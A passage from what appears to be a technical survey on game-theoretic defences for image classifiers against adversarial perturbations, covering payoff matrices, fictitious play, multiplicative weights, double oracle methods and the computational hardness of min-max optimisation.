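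A real attacker who can inspect the defended network, or test perturbations on it, might therefore cause much larger sets. On PathMNIST with APS, the value of 2.85 could rise substantially because it depends entirely on the SPSA-trained network's row. The defender could switch to the undefended model, but that model's worst case is 7.98. With RSCP, stronger attacks on the other classifiers could raise the value only from 7.00 to 7.05, because the defender can always return to the undefended model, whose row already includes attacks made for it.

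The listed attacks (FGSM, PGD, SPSA and CW) are also poorly suited to this game, because they are designed to cause a wrong label, while the payoff is the number of labels in the set. As the APS example shows, making a model certain of a wrong label can shrink its set. An attack designed to increase set size directly, such as OPSA, might do more harm than any of the four, and would be a natural next test of these defences.

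### An equilibrium within the list

The value of the game is guaranteed only against the listed attacks. Adding an attack may raise the value, either by giving the attacker a better option or by raising the thresholds, but can't lower it. If a classifier is added, the defender can ignore it, so the value can't rise. The value over all perturbations and all classifiers could therefore be higher or lower than 7.00.

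The matrix also assumes that the attacker either applies one attack from the list to every image or chooses among them at random, regardless of the image. Suppose that for half of the images a clean input gives a set of six labels and CW gives eight, and that the sizes are reversed for the other half. Both columns then average seven, but an attacker who picks whichever option gives the larger set for each image gets eight. The published averages don't show how much an attacker could gain this way on PathMNIST. A defender could find out by recording the largest set for each evaluation image before averaging. The coverage guarantee has a similar weakness, and taking the maximum score for each calibration example fixes it.

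Luo and colleagues acknowledge the restriction to known attacks in the journal version, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in January 2026. They report that in that version's experiments on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the equilibrium defences kept valid coverage with the smallest prediction sets. ImageNet has a thousand labels, which makes it a much harder setting than eight to eleven kinds of tissue or organ. Longer lists of attacks and classifiers also require methods that don't fill in the whole matrix.

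### Sampling error in the payoffs

Every entry in the matrix is an average over a limited number of images. If each entry is wrong by at most η, the computed strategy's true worst case is at most 2η above the true value of the game. One η accounts for the error in the strategy's estimated worst case, and the other for the error in the estimated value of the game. On PathMNIST with RSCP, no entry differs by more than 0.04 between the evaluation and test matrices. With η = 0.04, the strategy could be up to 0.08 of a label worse than the optimum, which is more than the 0.05 that mixing is expected to gain. The error bound alone therefore can't establish that the lottery beats the best single classifier, although the lottery was better by 0.04 on the test images.

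The test matrix may not be an independent confirmation. Luo and colleagues say that they average their results over several random splits. If they did so here, many of the same images contributed to both matrices, which would make the matrices more similar than if they came from separate samples. The defender has reason to mix only if the PGD-trained network has smaller sets on clean images than the undefended model, which is otherwise at least as good in every column. The reported difference is 0.14 of a label. In the separate experiment on coverage and size, Luo and colleagues report standard deviations of 0.06 to 0.07 for the average RSCP set sizes of these two networks on PathMNIST. If the two errors here are independent and of this size, the difference is only about one and a half standard deviations from zero.

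In that separate experiment, the difference has the opposite sign. The undefended model averages 5.64 labels on clean images, while the PGD-trained network averages 6.02. The undefended model also has the smallest sets of the four networks under every attack. A game built from those figures has a pure equilibrium in which the defender always uses the undefended model, the attacker always uses CW, and the sets average 5.95 labels.

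The original matrix is the more credible of the two. In the separate experiment, the undefended model's coverage under PGD fell to 56%, with only 4.08 labels per set. The same combination has 6.23 labels per set in the game, close to the 6.28 that gave 89% coverage when Luo and colleagues calibrated for PGD alone, so coverage in the game was probably near its target. However, the matrices give only set sizes, and a defender who wants to rely on such a game should print the coverage next to every entry.

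These errors matter less for the pure equilibria on OrganAMNIST and PathMNIST with APS, because the runner-up is almost as good. The SPSA-trained network beats the maximum classifier by 0.04 of a label on PathMNIST, and the PGD-trained network beats the maximum classifier by 0.02 on OrganAMNIST with RSCP. Sampling error could reverse either ranking, but the defender would lose very little by choosing the wrong model of the two. Choosing the undefended model by mistake would add five labels to the prediction set on PathMNIST and more than seven on OrganAMNIST, differences too large for any plausible sampling error to hide.

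## Approximating the defender's strategy when the options cannot be listed

The prediction-set-size game had six classifiers and five attacks, few enough to compute every payoff. In practice, a defender can give a network any weights, and an attacker can move each image to any point in the ε-ball. There are too many options to list, but each player can still search for a good reply to a given opponent, the attacker by running an attack such as PGD and the defender by training. The methods below build a strategy from these replies, so their guarantees weaken when the replies are poor.

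### Exploitability and the duality gap

Let J(p, q) be the expected payoff when the defender uses the mixed strategy p and the attacker uses q, and let v be the value of the game. The exploitability of p is

max_(q′) J(p, q′) − v,

the extra payoff that a best-responding attacker gets compared with equilibrium. In the two-by-two table from the opening section, the value is 3.5. Classifier 1 alone allows a payoff of 4, so its exploitability is 0.5, while the even mix has an exploitability of zero.

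In a large game nobody knows v, so researchers measure the duality gap instead:

Gap(p, q) = max_(q′) J(p, q′) − min_(p′) J(p′, q).

The value lies between the two terms, so the exploitability of p is never larger than the gap. A proof in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow* (2026) splits the gap into what the attacker could gain by switching to a best response and what the defender could gain by doing the same. The gap is zero exactly at an equilibrium. If the defender uses classifier 1 and the attacker chooses each attack with equal probability, the payoff is 3. The attacker could raise it to 4 and the defender couldn't lower it, so the gap is 1.

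### Adversarial training as alternating best responses

In its simplest form, adversarial training alternates between two best responses. The attacker finds the worst perturbations for the current model, and the defender finds the best model for the perturbed data. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) proves that this process can fail to converge, even in a game with a pure equilibrium.

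Their defender uses a linear classifier, which labels an input x as +1 or −1 according to the sign of w·x. The payoff is the average of max(0, 1 − y w·x) on the perturbed data plus a penalty on large weights. In their main example, one strong feature equals the label y with probability 0.7 and −y otherwise. About 2,000 weak features each have a mean of 0.01y and a standard deviation of 0.01. A single weak feature has the right sign 84% of the time, and all of them together identify the label almost perfectly. But the attacker can shift every feature by ε = 0.02, which is twice the size of a weak feature's mean but only 2% of the size of the strong feature.

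For inputs with label +1, the mean of a weak feature then changes as follows:

| Defender's weight on the feature | Attacker's shift | Mean after the attack | Defender's next weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.02 | −0.01 | Negative or zero |
| Negative | +0.02 | +0.03 | Positive or zero |

When a weight is positive, the attack makes the feature point the wrong way, so the defender reverses the weight. The next attack then makes the feature point the right way again. Balcan and colleagues prove that the weights also don't shrink to zero if there are enough weak features and the penalty on large weights is strong enough.

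At equilibrium, the attacker shifts each weak feature by exactly 0.01 towards the other label, which makes the feature's mean zero for both labels. The defender then has no reason to use the feature and sets its weight to zero, after which no other shift would help the attacker. Every equilibrium of the game has this same classifier.

The defender can find it without alternating, because the worst attack on a linear classifier has a simple formula. Substituting that formula into the payoff leaves an ordinary minimisation of

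E[ max(0, 1 − y w·x + ε Σ_i |w_i|) ] + (λ/2) Σ_i w_i².

Each unit of weight on a weak feature adds 0.01 to the average margin but lets the attacker subtract 0.02, so the best weight is zero. In the experiment, alternating training reached 100% accuracy on clean data and 0% under attack. Direct minimisation reached 70% in both cases, as expected for a classifier that relies on the strong feature.

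A test on real images suggests that the failure depends on how much the defender retrains in each round. Balcan and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten zeros from ones, with ε = 64/255 and five gradient steps per round. After ten rounds, accuracy under attack was about 80% with direct minimisation and 20% with alternation. With a single gradient step per round, the two methods did about equally well, which surprised the researchers. With one step per attack, both methods make the same update, because the gradient of the worst-case loss is the gradient of the ordinary loss at the worst perturbation. Standard adversarial training of neural networks also takes about one step per attacked batch. The proof of non-convergence therefore describes an extreme version of adversarial training, in which the defender retrains fully against each attack.

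The standard method, direct minimisation, is unreliable for neural networks. It needs the exact worst perturbation, which has no formula for a deep network. The loss is also not convex in the weights, so training may stop far from the best model.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AT-Field*, object to Balcan and colleagues' assumption that the features in a deep network are independent. They study a different game, in which the players are the training examples and each player's objective is to lower the loss of its own batch, so examples in the same batch share an objective. Two examples in different batches can pull the weights in opposite directions if they have similar representations but different labels, and attacks make this more likely by moving images towards other classes. The argument isn't conclusive, because training minimises the sum of all the batch losses, and gradient descent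 with shrinking steps can settle on a compromise.

Their remedy pairs each attacked image with the clean image whose representation in the network is most similar, and trains on both together. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.33% to 48.58% and clean accuracy from 82.25% to 83.07%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under AutoAttack fell slightly, from 26.61% to 26.51%, while clean accuracy rose by two percentage points. Training required 20–50% more computation. The method may help training, but it doesn't search for an equilibrium between attacker and defender.

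### Fictitious play

In fictitious play, which George Brown introduced in 1951, each player gives the best response to the opponent's average behaviour so far, not just to the latest move.

In the two-by-two table, suppose both players start with their first option. The attacker switches to attack 2 in the second round. The defender uses classifier 1 through round four, when attack 2 makes up three quarters of the attacks so far, and then switches to classifier 2. The gap between the players' average strategies is 0.5 after four rounds and 0.25 after eight. By then the defender has used each classifier four times, which is the equilibrium mix, but the players still choose a pure strategy each round and keep switching.

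Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the averages approach equilibrium in every finite zero-sum game. Her proof bounds the gap after t rounds at order t^(−1/(m+n−2)) for a game with m rows and n columns. With six classifiers and five attacks, the exponent is −1/9, so halving the gap might take 512 times as many rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the rate is t^(−1/2) for every game, which would reduce that factor to four.

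The conjecture is false. Daskalakis and Pan (2014), in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, refuted it for the case where an adversary breaks ties between equally good replies. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, found a ten-by-ten game in which the gap shrinks only as t^(−1/3), although no ties occur after the first move. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, showed that no single polynomial rate holds for all games. For every k ≥ 2, they construct a game with (k+1)² − 5 options per player and a gap of order t^(−1/k). Halving the gap takes 16 times as many rounds when k = 4 (20 options per player) and 256 times as many when k = 8 (76 options).

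These are constructed worst cases, and other games converge faster. For neural networks, the more basic problem is that the theorem requires finite lists of options and exact replies. To reply exactly, the defender would have to train a network to the global minimum of its loss on a mixture of all earlier attacks, and nobody can check that a trained network has reached that minimum.

### No-regret play

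The defender can get a much better guarantee by changing strategy gradually. A player's regret after T rounds is the player's total loss minus the total loss of the best single option in hindsight. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average regret per round shrinks to zero.

The multiplicative weights method achieves this for a list of n classifiers. Perdomo and Singer (2019), in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, use it as follows:

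1. Give every classifier the same probability.
2. Let the attacker find the perturbation v_t that does the most damage to the current lottery p_t.
3. Multiply each classifier's probability by (1−β)^loss, where loss is that classifier's loss under v_t, and rescale the probabilities to add up to one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for T rounds. The defender's final strategy p̄ is the average of all the lotteries, and the attacker's strategy q̄ picks one of the T perturbations at random.

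In the earlier example of two classifiers with separate weak spots, A and B, the value is 1/2. The defender starts with an even lottery, and the attacker moves the input to A, which fools classifier 1. With β = 0.5, the probabilities become 1/3 and 2/3. The attacker now does best to choose B, which fools classifier 2 and makes the lottery even again. If the attacker returns to A, the cycle repeats. The average lottery over the cycle is (5/12, 7/12), with a worst-case loss of 0.58. With β = 0.1, the second lottery is (0.47, 0.53), and the worst-case loss of the average falls to 0.51. With a smaller β, the average ends closer to equilibrium but takes longer to get there from a bad start.

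The guarantee takes only two inequalities to prove. Since v_t is the best response to p_t, it does at least as much damage as any fixed attack would have done in that round, so the average payoff is at least max_q J(p̄, q). By the definition of regret, the average payoff is also at most min_p J(p, q̄) plus the average regret. Therefore

Gap(p̄, q̄) ≤ regret/T ≤ √( ln n / (2T) ),

if the losses lie between 0 and 1 and the defender chooses β well. The number of possible attacks doesn't appear in the bound. The attacks can be infinite in number, as long as somebody can find the best one against a given lottery. Even the number of classifiers matters only through its logarithm.

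The bound is still conservative. In the game over PathMNIST images, sets could have up to nine labels, so the bound must be multiplied by nine. With six classifiers, it guarantees a gap of at most 0.85 labels after 100 rounds. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.05 labels, roughly what the defender stood to gain from mixing, takes about 29,000 rounds. Perdomo and Singer found that in practice the method needs far fewer rounds than the theory requires.

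The guarantee applies to the averages, not to the last lottery. *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* (2026) measures the gap of the average, best and last strategies separately for this reason. Averaging is easy when the classifiers are fixed, because only their probabilities change. If the defender trains a new network every round, the average is a lottery over all the networks, so the defender has to store every one. Averaging the networks' weights gives a different classifier, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

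Both premises fail when the defender trains networks against each other's attacks. The defender then has no fixed list of n classifiers, and methods that keep regret low over continuous weights generally need a loss that is convex in those weights. The attacker's reply is also inexact. If each reply falls short of the best one by up to δ, the error adds a term to the bound that does not shrink with more rounds. *Solving Combinatorial Games using Products, Projections and Lexicographically Optimal Bases* (2016) proves a bound of this kind in which the term is 2δ.

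### The double oracle method

The double oracle method also uses best responses, in this case to enlarge a small payoff table only where necessary. As *DO-GAN* (2021) describes it, the method starts with a few options for each player and solves that small game exactly, for example with the linear program from the previous section. Each player then searches all their options for the best response to the other's equilibrium strategy. The method adds any response that improves a player's payoff to the table and repeats these steps until neither player can improve. The strategies are then an equilibrium of the full game.

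For example, suppose the table for the PathMNIST game with RSCP scores starts with only the SPSA-trained network and the FGSM attack. The attacker may also leave images clean.

| Round | Equilibrium of the small table | Attacker's best response | Defender's best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SPSA-trained against FGSM: 7.86 | Clean images: 8.84 | Undefended model: 6.33 |
| 2 | Undefended against clean images: 7.05 | No improvement: 7.05 | PGD-trained: 6.91 |
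| 3 | 47% undefended, 53% PGD-trained: 6.98 | CW: 7.12 | No improvement: 6.98 |
| 4 | 61% undefended, 39% PGD-trained: 7.00 | No improvement: 7.00 | No improvement: 7.00 |

The two best responses in each row give lower and upper bounds on the value of the full game. After round one, the value lies between 6.33 and 8.84 labels, and after round two between 6.91 and 7.05. A defender who accepts an exploitability of at most 0.14 labels could therefore stop after round two and use the undefended model. The bounds don't tighten every round, because the strategy in round three does worse against its best response than the one in round two. By round four, the table has three of the six classifiers and three of the five attacks, and its solution is the equilibrium of the full game.

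With a table this small, the method saves no work, because finding the best responses means reading every row and column. It is useful when each new row requires training a network. In a finite game the method always ends, though in the worst case it adds every option first. Networks with continuous weights give infinitely many options, so the method may never end, and each search finds only an approximate best response. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019), which studies how to prioritize security alerts, trains neural networks to find the best responses and stops when neither player's network improves on the current payoff. *Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025) caps the number of rounds to limit the running time. The result may then not be an equilibrium, but the last pair of best responses still gives an estimate of how far it is from one.

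### Lotteries over trained networks

Meunier and colleagues give two algorithms for finding the best lottery over L fixed classifiers. One alternates between an approximate best attack and a small change to the probabilities in the direction that lowers the loss. After T rounds, the best lottery found so far has a worst-case loss within

2δ + 2M√L/√T

of the optimum, where M is the largest possible loss and δ is the error in the attack. With four classifiers, M = 1 and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 0.04 plus 2δ.

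The other algorithm draws m random points in each ball instead of searching for the best attack. It replaces the maximum loss with a smooth average that gives more weight to the most harmful points. Lowering the parameter α brings this average closer to the maximum, but it also loosens the bound on the sampling error, which contains the factor e^(M/α)/√m. For M = 1 and α = 0.1, the exponential is about 22,000, so the bound is useless without billions of points per image. In a two-dimensional example with ten linear classifiers, 1,000 random points per input were enough, and the best lottery had a lower loss than the best single classifier once ε was above 2. Random points are a much weaker attack on an image with thousands of pixel values.

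Neither guarantee covers the neural networks that Meunier and colleagues trained against the current lottery, because the networks kept changing. The gain of just over one point on CIFAR-10 comes from the better of two runs in each setting. The researchers also used attacks on the test images to decide which stage of training to keep. Both choices tend to inflate the measured accuracy of every method in the comparison. Chance could also explain much of the gain, since it is so small and there were only two runs in each setting.

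*Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, from 2022, used published defences instead of training new ones. These included networks trained on attacks, defences that apply random transformations to the image, and spiking networks, which imitate the pulses of biological neurons. On average, only 21.6% of the perturbations made for one defence also fooled another, which suggested that attacks would be much less effective if the attacker did not know which defence was in use. The best single defence kept 45% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 11% on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, under its worst attack in the study. The equilibrium lottery, whose options included votes among several defences, kept 63% and 24.5%.

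The paper's headline gain of 37.3 points on CIFAR-10 also relies on a detector that can reject an image instead of labelling it. Rejecting an attacked image counts as a success, but accuracy on unattacked images fell from 96.2% to 82.9%. Each robustness figure is the lowest result across the attacks in the study, so a new attack on the lottery could lower it.

A single network can also supply several classifiers. A multi-exit network can answer partway through its layers, which saves time on easy images. With four exits, the defender can average the outputs of any of 15 sets of exits, and the attacker can target any of the same 15. *Rethinking the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Exit Neural Networks in an Attack-Defense Game* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates the 15-by-15 table of accuracies from a sample of images and has the defender draw a set of exits from the equilibrium lottery.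 An attack works best when it targets the exits that the defender uses, so the lottery helps by making the attacker more likely to target the wrong ones.

On CIFAR-10, under the most effective PGD attack in the table against each defender's strategy, the lottery kept 52.77% accuracy, compared with 50.65% for always using the same exits and 49.82% for an ordinary network with one exit. On SVHN, with a different network, the lottery kept 45.32% and the single-exit network 43.35%. Because the lottery needs only one network, it uses far fewer computing resources than the mixtures of Meunier and colleagues.

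### Why weak attacks make a defence look optimal

All these methods use a best-response search both to find the strategy and to evaluate it. If a strategy's true worst-case payoff is R but the search finds only an attack with payoff R − δ, the measured exploitability is too low by δ. Poor training on the defender's side makes the lower end of the bracket too high. Both errors can only make the gap look smaller than it is.

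The PathMNIST example shows how this can mislead a defender. Suppose the attacker's search tries only clean images, FGSM and PGD. In round three, the search finds nothing that raises the payoff above 6.98, so the method stops and reports a gap of zero. But CW would raise the payoff to 7.12. The supposed equilibrium has an exploitability of 0.12 labels, more than twice that of using the undefended model.

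Perdomo and Singer measured such an error in a case where the exact best response was available. They trained five linear classifiers, each on a different random quarter of the pixels, to recognise the digits 0, 1 and 2. The five predictions divide the input space into at most 3⁵ = 243 regions, so an algorithm can find the best attack by checking each region. They measured the share of images that a defender who knew the attacker's mixed strategy could still get right by choosing the best classifier for each image. This share was 52% when the attacker searched with PGD and 16.8% when the search was exact. Both attacks used multiplicative weights, so the difference came from the search.

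No exact search exists for five ImageNet networks, but better approximate searches gave lower figures on the same measure. An attack on the networks' average output left 55%. A single attack designed to fool as many of the networks as possible left 36%, and mixing such attacks with multiplicative weights left 24.2%. The networks were the same throughout, so stopping at the first attack would have greatly overstated how well choosing among them at random could work.

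The multi-exit experiments contain a similar case. Earlier evaluations always attacked either one fixed exit or all the exits in a standard way. For a network that answered from its third exit, accuracy was 55.92% under the strongest of these evaluations using AutoAttack. When Xu and colleagues aimed the same attack at the exit in use, accuracy fell to 42.40%.

With TRADES training on CIFAR-10, their own lottery raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 5.7 points, from 42.06% to 47.77%. But under PGD with 100 steps, its accuracy was only 45.87%. AutoAttack is normally the stronger attack, and the researchers suspect that parts of it work poorly when the defender uses exits it didn't target. Comparing each defence under its own worst attack reduces the gain to 3.8 points. Even that may be too high, because the attacker in this game can only choose a set of exits. A stronger attacker could weight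 each exit's loss by its probability in the lottery, or attack the exits one at a time, as the ARC attack does with the networks in a randomised ensemble.

### From accuracy to uncertainty

All the applied work in this section measures accuracy. None of it measures calibration, a proper loss or the size of prediction sets, so it provides no evidence that these methods protect uncertainty estimates. But the algorithms don't depend on a particular payoff, and some payoffs for uncertainty suit them better than label errors do.

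The full Brier score is a good candidate. Since it never exceeds 2, the multiplicative weights bound for a list of networks holds once the bound is doubled. Instead of drawing one network, the defender can then report the average of the networks' forecasts, weighted by their final probabilities, and the guarantee still holds, apart from the error in the attack search. An attacker can also follow the gradient of the Brier score directly, but would need a substitute for label errors because they change in jumps.

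The double oracle method is harder to apply to the prediction-set-size game. It assumes that adding a column leaves the other entries unchanged, but in this game a new attack can raise the thresholds and change the whole table. The defender would then have to recompute every entry in each round, and the earlier brackets would no longer apply. Thresholds that cover the whole ε-ball from the start avoid this but make the sets larger.

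If the defender instead sets the thresholds from attacked calibration data, a weak attack search does more harm than it does when the attacker targets accuracy. The search misses the perturbations that enlarge the sets most, and it also makes the thresholds too low. The sets then look small partly because the thresholds are too low, and they will leave out true labels under a stronger attack.

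## How hard these games are to solve

The game with six classifiers and five attacks can be solved as a small linear program. When the defender may choose any network weights and the attacker any perturbation, the payoff table becomes too large to write down. Computing a single best response can also be intractable, and there may be no efficient way to reach even a local equilibrium by searching over both players' continuous choices.

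### The size of the payoff table

Computers can solve a linear program in time polynomial in the size of its table, but the table grows exponentially with the number of input features. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. With ε = 8/255, the attacker can set each one to as many as 17 levels, which gives up to 17³⁰⁷² (about 10³⁷⁸⁰) perturbed versions of one image. The number of strategies for the defender grows even faster if every classifier is allowed. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 possible inputs and 2¹⁰²⁴ (about 10³⁰⁸) ways to divide them between two labels.

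The game can still be tractable despite these numbers. For a fixed list of classifiers, the multiplicative weights method needs only the best attack on each lottery, so most of the difficulty is in finding that attack.

### Finding the worst perturbation

A problem is in the class NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. It is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it could also be used to solve every problem in NP efficiently. Most computer scientists think no such algorithm exists. The standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes every clause in a list true, where a typical clause is "a or b or not c".

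Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, translate 3-SAT into a question about ReLU networks, which are built from weighted sums and the function max(0, z). Let each input x_j run from 0 (false) to 1 (true), and let "not x_j" be 1 − x_j. If s_i is the sum of the three terms in clause i, then

min(1, s_i) = 1 − max(0, 1 − s_i)

is 1 when the clause is true and 0 when it is false. Adding up these values counts the true clauses.

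Inputs between 0 and 1 need special treatment, because setting every input to one half makes every clause count as true. Katz and colleagues add a component meant to exclude such inputs, but as printed it also accepts one half. A penalty repairs the argument. With m clauses, let the network compute

F(x) = Σ_i min(1, s_i) − m Σ_j min(x_j, 1 − x_j).

Rounding an input to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, lowers each clause's value by at most the distance moved. It also removes a penalty at least as large as the total loss across all m clauses. The maximum of F is therefore the largest number of clauses that can be true at the same time, which is m if the formula has a solution and at most m − 1 otherwise.

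Let the original image have every value at one half, let ε be one half in the L∞ distance, and let the network give label 1 the probability σ(10(F − m + 1/2)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The original image gets label 0 with near certainty. The attacker can raise the probability of label 1 to 99.3% if the formula has a solution, but no higher than 0.7% if it has none. So even a rough estimate of the worst-case confidence would solve 3-SAT.

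The attacker's other aims are just as hard in this example. If the true label is 0 and a label needs a probability of 0.38 to enter the prediction set, the attacker can break coverage exactly when the formula has a solution. The highest entropy the attacker can reach is 1 bit if the formula has a solution and below 0.06 bits if it doesn't.

Several papers prove related results with different restrictions. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) shows that maximising the loss of a ReLU network over a box of perturbations is NP-hard. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) uses a network whose maximum, like that of F, shows whether a formula has a solution. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) encodes all the formula's truth values in the base-4 digits of a single input number, with 1 for true and 3 for false, so the search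 can be hard even with few inputs and narrow layers. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that even approximating the worst-case output within a certain fixed error is NP-hard for some very narrow networks.

### Training and rejecting inputs

Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, compare the attacker's task with the defender's. For inputs of fixed precision, deciding whether a perturbation in the ε-ball changes a ReLU network's label is NP-complete. The defender has to find weights for which no perturbation in the ball changes the label. This problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, even when the network must be robust on only one input.

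Problems in Σ₂ᵖ involve deciding whether some choice works against every reply. According to a standard conjecture, they remain hard even for a computer that can solve any NP problem in one step. In the proof, the weights encode one group of truth values and the perturbation encodes another. The result depends on restricting the weights, since a network that always outputs the same label is trivially robust.

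Marro and Lombardi suggest that this asymmetry helps explain why researchers so often break published defences. They also describe a defence that reverses it. For each input, the defender searches the surrounding ε-ball for a point with a different label and rejects the input if there is one. Suppose an attacker moves x to x′, within distance ε, and changes its label. Then x is within ε of x′ and has a different label, so an exact search finds such a point and the defender rejects x′.

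Running this defence is NP-hard, and finding a larger perturbation that defeats it is Σ₂ᵖ-hard. The defence also rejects every clean input within ε of a decision boundary.

### Local min-max points

When both players choose from continuous sets, a saddle point may not exist. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, give the example

min_(x∈[0,1]) max_(y∈[0,1]) (x − y)².

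Some games have no saddle point, meaning a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by moving alone. For example, if the defender chooses x to match y and the attacker chooses y to be far from x, one of them can always gain by moving. Deciding whether a smooth game has even an approximate saddle point is NP-hard.

They therefore study a weaker target, the local min-max point, where neither player can gain more than ε by moving a distance of at most δ. (Here ε is an error in the payoff, not a perturbation limit.) If the gradient of the payoff changes by at most L per unit of distance, such points always exist for δ < √(2ε/L). For example, with L = 1 and ε = 0.02, they exist for any δ below 0.2.

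A local min-max point can be a poor defence. In the example, x = y = 0.3 qualifies for small δ because both derivatives are zero. But if the defender stays at x = 0.3, an attacker who switches to y = 1 gets 0.49. A defender who chooses x = 0.5 never loses more than 0.25.

Daskalakis and colleagues prove that finding a local min-max point is PPAD-complete when the constraints can link the players' choices. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution. Its standard example is a network of one-way streets in which at most one street enters and one leaves each junction. The network is too large to write out, but a short program can compute which junctions come before and after any given one. The task is to start at the beginning of one path and find an end or another start. One must exist, because a path in a finite network has to stop somewhere, but following the path may take exponentially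 many steps.

Finding a Nash equilibrium in a general two-player game is PPAD-complete. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem, though PPAD-completeness is weaker evidence of difficulty than NP-hardness.

Finding a local minimum is much easier than solving these games. Each step of gradient descent lowers the loss, and a bounded loss can fall only so far. In a game, the defender's moves lower the payoff and the attacker's moves raise it. The search can therefore return to earlier points, and the payoff at a point gives little idea of how much progress the search has made.

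### The role of coupled constraints

The original hardness proof uses coupled constraints, meaning that one player's choice limits what the other may choose. In the proof, the defender's and attacker's points must stay close to each other. Adversarial training has no such constraint, since a network's weights don't affect which perturbations fit in the ε-ball. The proof therefore left open whether games without coupled constraints are hard.

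Constraints that link the two players' choices can by themselves make a game hard to solve. When the payoff is linear in each player's choice and the players' constraints are separate, the game can be solved as a linear program. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) shows that, for the same kind of payoff, the problem becomes PPAD-hard when the players face different constraints that can depend on each other's choices.

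*The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, February 2026) settled the open question by proving that finding a local min-max point is PPAD-hard even when each player can choose any point in a cube, whatever the other chooses. The proof uses a payoff that imitates a logical circuit, in which a large distance between the players' variables stands for 1 and a small distance for 0. If every gate works, the local min-max point solves a PPAD-hard circuit problem. If some gate fails, the players' variables must nearly coincide there, and their common position solves another PPAD-hard problem.

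Three further results followed within months:

- In May, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, proved that any algorithm that learns about the payoff only through its values and gradients needs exponentially many queries in the worst case. This holds without any unproved conjecture, and unlimited computing between queries doesn't help.
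- In June, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*, proved PPAD-hardness for quadratic payoffs in which each variable appears in at most three terms. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) reached a similar result independently and showed that a zero-sum game between two teams of two is PPAD-complete.
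- In October, Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026), in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, considered players with one variable each. A deterministic algorithm may need on the order of 1/√ε queries, so an error 10,000 times smaller can take 100 times as many. They also proved hardness for CLS, a class inside PPAD that includes finding very precise local minima.

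How hard a game is to solve depends heavily on the shape of its payoff. If the payoff is convex in the defender's choice and concave in the attacker's, efficient algorithms find a global solution. If it is concave only in the attacker's choice, they can still find a suitable local solution in time polynomial in 1/ε and the number of variables. The loss of a deep network generally has neither property.

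When the players randomize over their choices, the expected payoff is linear in each player's probabilities, so the game has a value under the conditions given by Meunier and colleagues, and the PPAD results for pure choices don't apply. The remaining difficulties are the size of the payoff table and the search for best responses.

### Worst cases and ordinary networks

All these theorems rule out an algorithm that works efficiently on every instance. Their proofs use networks and payoffs built to encode logical problems, and ordinary training may never produce similar ones. Marro and Lombardi chose their networks without considering how likely such networks are to arise in practice, and they call for research on average cases.

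Their own experiments suggest that typical small networks are much easier to attack. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they computed the exact distance from an image to the nearest decision boundary and compared it with the best result from seven ordinary attacks. That best result overestimated the distance by only 2.04% to 4.65% on average. The exact search was possible only because the networks were small, so the gap might be wider for larger networks or for defences that mislead gradient-based attacks.

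Some simple classifiers have no hard instances. For a linear classifier, a formula gives the worst perturbation, as in the game of Balcan and colleagues. Marro and Lombardi also cite an efficient algorithm by Awasthi and co-authors for classifiers that output the sign of a quadratic polynomial. It either finds a successful perturbation or proves that none exists.

### Fraud detection with a single parameter

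Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, solve a game in which the defender may use any classifier. Incoming cases are either legitimate or attacks. Each attacker belongs to one of m types with different gains and freely chooses the features of its case. The defender knows how common each type is but not which type produced a given case, so the game is Bayesian.

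With |V| possible inputs there are 2^|V| classifiers, but the payoff depends only on the probability π(v) of flagging each input v. This leaves |V| numbers. Let type i gain u_i(v) if undetected and lose d_i(v) if detected. To keep the expected gain of each type at or below a cap G_i with as few false alarms as possible, the defender flags v with probability

π_G(v) = max{ 0, max_i (u_i(v) − G_i)/(u_i(v) + d_i(v)) }.

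The defender only has to choose the m caps, and its guaranteed payoff is a concave, piecewise linear function of them. A linear program finds the best caps in time polynomial in |V|. If |V| is too large, the program can use a sample instead. To play the strategy, the defender draws a threshold t uniformly between 0 and 1 and flags every v with π_G(v) ≥ t.

Their credit-card example has one type of fraudster, who gains the amount A of an undetected transaction and nothing if caught. The formula becomes π(A) = max(0, 1 − G/A), which limits the fraudster's expected gain to G for every amount. Blocking a legitimate transaction costs the bank a fraction ℓ of its amount. If a share a of all transactions is fraudulent, the expected cost is

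a·G + (1 − a)·ℓ·E[max(0, A − G)],

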